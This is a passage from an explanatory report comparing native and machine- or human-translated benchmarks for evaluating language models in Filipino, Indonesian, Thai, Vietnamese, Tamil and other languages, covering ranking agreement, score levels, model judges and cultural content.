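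One local exam question supports the team's view that top-down tests are needed too. The question, from a Philippine driving test, is about the meaning of a green arrow on a traffic light. All the regional models chose the answer that vehicles may not go where the arrow points, a mistake that a test about manners and family life would not have caught.

FilBench also confirms that choosing answers and writing Filipino are different skills. The models averaged 61% in the cultural category but 17% in translation, where a program scored how closely their wording matched a reference translation. SEA-LION v3 70B translated "Tom winked at Mary" into a sentence that wasn't Filipino. Kalahi's multiple-choice scores wouldn't reflect such failures, which is a good reason for the newer version in *SEA-LION-v4.8*, where one model grades another's free-form answers.

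In 2024, however, Montalan and colleagues wrote that models such as ChatGPT were too biased towards Western culture to judge cultural answers, and that people from the culture had to do it. They also planned to investigate model judges next, so the new grading is unsurprising. But their objection still applies unless the model's marks agree with Filipino readers' marks.

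## How well translated tests stand in for native ones

The team's case depends on translated tests giving different results from native ones. The direct way to check this is to give the same models a native test and a matching translated one. BHASA's translated pronoun puzzles and native reflexive questions were too different to compare this way, but other researchers have made closer comparisons.

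The evidence suggests that translated tests are much better at ranking models than at measuring their level in a particular language. A translated test may therefore be good enough for a buyer who only needs to know which of two models is better. It may not be good enough for a developer who needs accurate scores to decide whether a model's Thai is ready for release or whether its Khmer needs work more urgently.

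### Ranking models

In *SeaExam and SeaBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the comparison closest to Susanto's work, testing nine small models in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. They compared SeaExam, a set of 5,451 multiple-choice questions from school exams, with 2,850 MMLU questions translated by Google Translate. They also compared SeaBench, a set of 300 two-step requests, most of them written from scratch by native linguists, with a translation of MT-Bench.

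Averaged over the three languages, SeaExam and the translated MMLU rank all nine models in the same order. One reason may be that nearly half of SeaExam is maths and science. For example, the answer to a native Vietnamese question about which type of habitat has the most biodiversity isn't specific to Vietnam.

SeaBench agreed less well with its translated counterpart, MT-Bench. AI Singapore's SEA-LION v2 came third on SeaBench, with 6.14 points out of 10, but sixth on the machine-translated MT-Bench, with 5.17. It also came sixth on a version translated by professional linguists, with 5.26, so poor translation doesn't explain the drop. Both tests use two-step requests and the same model judge, so the most likely explanation is the subjects of the questions.

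Five of the six researchers worked with Alibaba, whose SeaLLMs model competes with SEA-LION, so they had no obvious reason to favour SEA-LION. But it beat the next two models by only 0.05 points on SeaBench, which has 100 requests per language. The two other regional models, SeaLLMs and Sailor, scored only about 0.2 points higher on SeaBench than on the machine-translated test, so the result may be specific to SEA-LION.

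Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, compared 11 mostly larger models across 31 languages. Native speakers wrote 500 short-answer questions per language about paragraphs from popular Wikipedia pages, after annotators removed subjects that were too widely known. Translators then put the English questions into the other 30 languages. Switching from local questions to translated English ones did not change the overall ranking of the models.

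That ranking averages results over many languages, and none of the 11 models specialised in Southeast Asia. A model unusually good in Thai alone would rank barely higher in such an average. The MultiLoKo result is therefore compatible with SEA-LION's lower place on the translated MT-Bench.

### Does a translated score add any information?

Strong models tend to do well on every test, so two tests can produce similar rankings even if they measure different things. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this effect. They ran 29 models on native tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian, and on MMLU machine-translated with DeepL. Two of the native tests came from *INCLUDE*, a collection of local exam questions (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024).

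For each language, Thellmann and colleagues first predicted a model's native score from its size and its score on Belebele, the reading test, which served as a measure of language proficiency. They then added the translated MMLU score to the formula:

- native score ≈ a + b × log(size) + c × Belebele score
- native score ≈ a + b × log(size) + c × Belebele score + d × translated MMLU score

The numbers a, b, c and d are the values that best fit the native scores. R² is the share of the variation in native scores that a formula accounts for, and its increase from the first formula to the second shows how much the translated test adds to the prediction.

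They called a result "robust" if the improvement was statistically significant, the plausible range for d excluded zero, and d stayed positive and significant when they left out any one of 17 model families. A result was "marginal" if the improvement was significant but failed either of the other two checks. It was "null" if the improvement was not significant and the range for d included zero.

| Native test | Rank agreement | Increase in R² | Result |
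|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional exams | 0.89 | 0.128 | robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 0.024 | robust |
| Lithuanian local exams | 0.87 | 0.076 | robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes | 0.85 | 0.041 | robust |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 0.009 | marginal |
| Estonian local exams | 0.72 | 0.059 | marginal |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 0.035 | null |

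The rank agreement here is Kendall's tau, which compares how two tests order every pair of models. With 29 models there are 406 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means the two tests order roughly 22 pairs differently, and a tau of 0.51 means they order roughly 100 differently. For the Swedish exams, the native and translated tests had the same top five models. For the facts about Sweden, they shared only three of the top five, so a buyer drawing up a shortlist could easily miss a good model.

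The last column shows how certain an effect is but is a poor guide to its size. The translated score added more for the facts about Sweden (0.035) than for the Estonian school exams (0.024), where model size and reading ability already accounted for 95.4% of the variation. The plausible range for the Swedish facts runs from 0 to 0.163, so the translated test may add something that 29 models are too few to reveal. Belebele, the reading test, is also translated, so the null result shows only that translated MMLU adds nothing detectable to another translated test, not that translated tests are useless for Swedish facts.

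Thellmann and colleagues think that a translated test works best when its subjects overlap with those of the native one. The exam results fit this well. But a translated test can also work when the native one has local content. Translated MMLU agreed closely with the Norwegian quizzes, which cover national culture and current affairs, and with the Danish citizenship tests, in which about 95% of the questions need cultural or regional knowledge.

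The test of facts about Sweden was also the only one without answer options, so either the subject or the format could explain the weak agreement. The study is also limited as a guide to Southeast Asia because it includes no Asian language and only one translation system, and Swedish is far closer to English than Thai or Tamil is. Its method is well worth repeating with SEA-HELM's native tests and the regional models.

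### Measuring a model's level

Translated tests can rank models in the same order as native ones and still give very different scores. In MultiLoKo, a model's score in a single language differed by up to 22 points depending on whether the questions were written locally or translated from English. The differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so GPT-4o's average over all languages changed by only about a third of a point. A developer who looked only at the average would miss them.

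Using translated questions instead of local ones also changed which languages looked hardest for the models. The rank correlation between the two difficulty orderings was 0.78, where 1 would mean the same order. Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated data may be suitable for comparing models but is less suitable for deciding which languages to improve.

Nobody can be sure that local questions are equally hard in every language. Tagalog, the basis of Filipino, had the second-highest average score of the 31 languages, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its questions were easier. Some of the 22-point gap may also come from differences in question difficulty rather than in a model's command of the language. Translated questions avoid this problem, but a Tagalog speaker may have little use for a score that measures how well a model answers, in Tagalog, the questions English speakers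 look up.

The main trade-off is that a native test can fit local needs better than a translated one, but its scores are harder to compare with those for other languages.

Translating in the opposite direction helps a little. When Hupkes and Bogoychev had the local questions translated into English, Bengali went from one of the hardest languages to the fourth easiest, which suggests that the models struggled more with Bengali than with the questions. For most languages, though, the models did better in the original language than in English, by about 6 points on average for the two best models. An English version of a local test would therefore underestimate what those models know.

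*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) uses the same idea on a much larger scale, with over 220,000 questions from local sources in 91 languages, each paired with an English translation. It separates widely documented facts about a place from knowledge that appears mainly in local sources. Leading models generally did worse on this local knowledge than on other kinds, so the gap that concerns Susanto's team had not closed by November 2026.

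### Agreement with users

When a native test and a translated one disagree, their scores alone don't show which test is better. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used people's preferences as an outside standard. They ranked 30 models on several tests and compared those rankings with the ones from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers.

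For Chinese, machine-translated MMLU had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the users' votes, and human-translated MMLU had 0.49. CMMLU, which consists of questions from Chinese exams, had 0.68. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that "localized benchmarks are crucial".

The native test did better, but this result covers only one native test in one language. With 30 models, a measured correlation of 0.68 is compatible with a true value between about 0.42 and 0.84, and a measured 0.49 is compatible with one between about 0.14 and 0.73. The gap may be more certain than these overlapping ranges suggest, because both tests were run on the same models.

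Two translated tests also matched the Chinese votes better than CMMLU did. The correlation was 0.82 for a machine-translated set of science questions and 0.86 for a set of translated maths problems. What a test measures evidently matters at least as much as where its questions come from. The voters aren't typical users, since many people visit Chatbot Arena to try out models. A vote for the better answer in Chinese may also have nothing to do with Chinese culture.

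In the paper's survey of benchmarks from 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024, 61.4% were not translated, so native tests are common in research. But Hupkes and Bogoychev point out that the multilingual tests most often used to evaluate language models are translations from English.

### Faulty wording and missing local content

The team's complaints about bad wording and foreign content need different remedies, and the evidence for them is different too.

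Bad wording mostly lowers scores and has little effect on how models rank. When Hupkes and Bogoychev replaced human translations with machine ones, every model's average fell, by 2% to 34% of its earlier score. The rankings from the two versions had a correlation of 0.97, and only neighbouring models with statistically indistinguishable scores swapped places. Machine translation may make some questions unanswerable, but it seems to do so for all the models alike.

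Machine translation doesn't always lower scores. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) compared human and machine translations of culturally sensitive questions. In French, the models generally did better on the human version. In Yoruba, a West African language, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on the machine version. Singh and colleagues think this is because models learn such languages largely from machine-translated text. If so, a machine-translated test can overstate a model's ability in the languages where developers have the least native text to check it against.

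Better software can fix some of the wording. Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, describe how translating a question separately from its answer options can give the answer away. Suppose an English question asks whether Anna or Peter was tired in a story. In a language with gendered adjectives, the word for "tired" may have a feminine ending, so the model can choose Anna without understanding the story. Indonesian and Vietnamese have no such endings, but Tamil verbs mark gender.

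Their most elaborate method has a language model write several translations of the whole item. A judge model ranks the candidates repeatedly, with each one appearing once in every position, because judge models tend to favour candidates that appear early. The judge then corrects the winner. With five candidates, this takes 11 model calls and is still far cheaper than paying a translator.

Yukhymenko and colleagues used their methods to translate four English tests into eight Eastern and Southern European languages. Models scored higher on the new translations than on existing ones, by an average of 0.94% on MMLU and 3.42% on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. The researchers count the higher scores as further evidence of quality, which is doubtful because removing accidental clues to the answer should make a test harder. Their better evidence is that a judge model from another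 company preferred their Ukrainian MMLU to the older Global MMLU version on 8,750 questions and preferred the older version on 2,016. Even so, models scored higher on a professional Bulgarian translation of Winogrande than on the automatic one.

Better translation doesn't remove a test's foreign content. To measure how much of this content MMLU has, Singh and colleagues had people label 2,850 of its questions. They found that 28% needed cultural, regional or dialect knowledge, and of those that needed regional knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. A "culturally sensitive" question in Global MMLU is therefore usually about the West, and doing well on it in Indonesian is weak evidence that a model knows about Indonesia.

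Singh and colleagues recommend reporting the sensitive questions separately because they change the ranking more. Among 14 models, they found an average of 5.7 changes from the ranking on all 2,850 questions when they used only the sensitive questions, and 3.4 when they used only the neutral ones. But the neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so the ranking based on them was bound to be closer to the overall one. Thellmann and colleagues compared the two kinds of question directly in their five languages and found that the rankings agreed very well, with a tau of 0.91 to 0.94. The labels help find American content, but the evidence that this content distorts rankings is weaker than it first appears.

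### What each kind of test costs

Several teams have tried to get more local content than translation allows, or to make translation safer. Each approach gives something up:

| Approach | Languages | Main expense | Same questions in every language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved machine translation | 8 | repeated calls to a model | yes |
| Translation with culture labels | 42, including English | translators and people to label questions | yes |
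| Local exams, as in INCLUDE | 44 | finding and cleaning exam papers | no |
| Everyday requests, as in SeaBench | 3 | linguists who write and check requests | no |
| Community-written prompts, as in Samiksha | 11 | local writers and human judges | no |

Global MMLU lists Indonesian, Malay, Vietnamese and Filipino, but in its 2024 release only Indonesian had a full professional translation. Volunteers had corrected part of the Malay and Vietnamese versions, while Filipino was entirely machine-translated. A developer who relied on that release would have the least reliable questions for Filipino and none for Thai, Tamil or Burmese, which SEA-HELM covers.

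Exams are the easiest source of native questions because teachers have already written and checked them. The questions have agreed answers, and a program can mark them. But exams test what schools teach, which is the team's objection to "top-down" tests, and a Thai exam may be harder than an Indonesian one.

SeaBench is closer to what people ask. Its linguists took some questions unchanged from popular local forums, such as one about when Ramkhamhaeng University in Bangkok admits new students and what it charges. In one Indonesian safety item, the user asks for believable work accidents that wouldn't require a hospital stay, in order to claim on the national accident insurance. A translated safety test would be unlikely to include this kind of fraud. Liu and colleagues also compared their tests with 4,658 real requests to chatbots in the three languages and found that the native tests resembled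 those requests more than the translated tests did.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge answers to open-ended requests, which are expensive to mark. To check its judgments, they asked one professional linguist per language to compare pairs of answers. GPT-4o agreed with the linguists on 64.9% of the comparisons, against 33% expected from guessing. Agreement rose to 91.3% when ties were left out, but fewer than half of the comparisons remained. GPT-4o was good at spotting clear winners in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, but much less reliable when answers were close. SEA-HELM's developers could publish the same kind of check for their own judge.

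Bhat, Hamna and colleagues show in *Samiksha* that a participatory test can be much larger than Kalahi, which has 150 items. They asked 14 Indian civil-society organisations what people need to know about health, law, education and finance. Paid native speakers then wrote over 23,000 prompts in 11 languages, including Tamil and English. In one prompt, a user can't speak freely to her gynaecologist, who tells her mother everything, and wants to change doctors without making it awkward. A question like this depends on family relations as much as on medicine, and would rarely appear in an exam.

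The project also collected 150,000 judgements from native speakers on the answers of 17 models. Bhat and colleagues found significant differences between these judgements and those of model judges, which is a reason to keep human judges despite their cost. Because the prompt writers worked separately in each language, a lower score in Tamil than in Hindi could mean worse answers, harder prompts or stricter judges. Researchers can use Samiksha to compare models within Tamil, but they can't easily use it to tell whether a model serves Tamil speakers as well as Hindi speakers.

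A shared set of translated questions would help compare a model's performance across languages, as long as native speakers had checked the wording and the questions didn't depend on one country's culture. SEA-HELM already contains both translated and native tests, and reporting their scores separately would let readers see how a model compares across languages and how well it handles local material.
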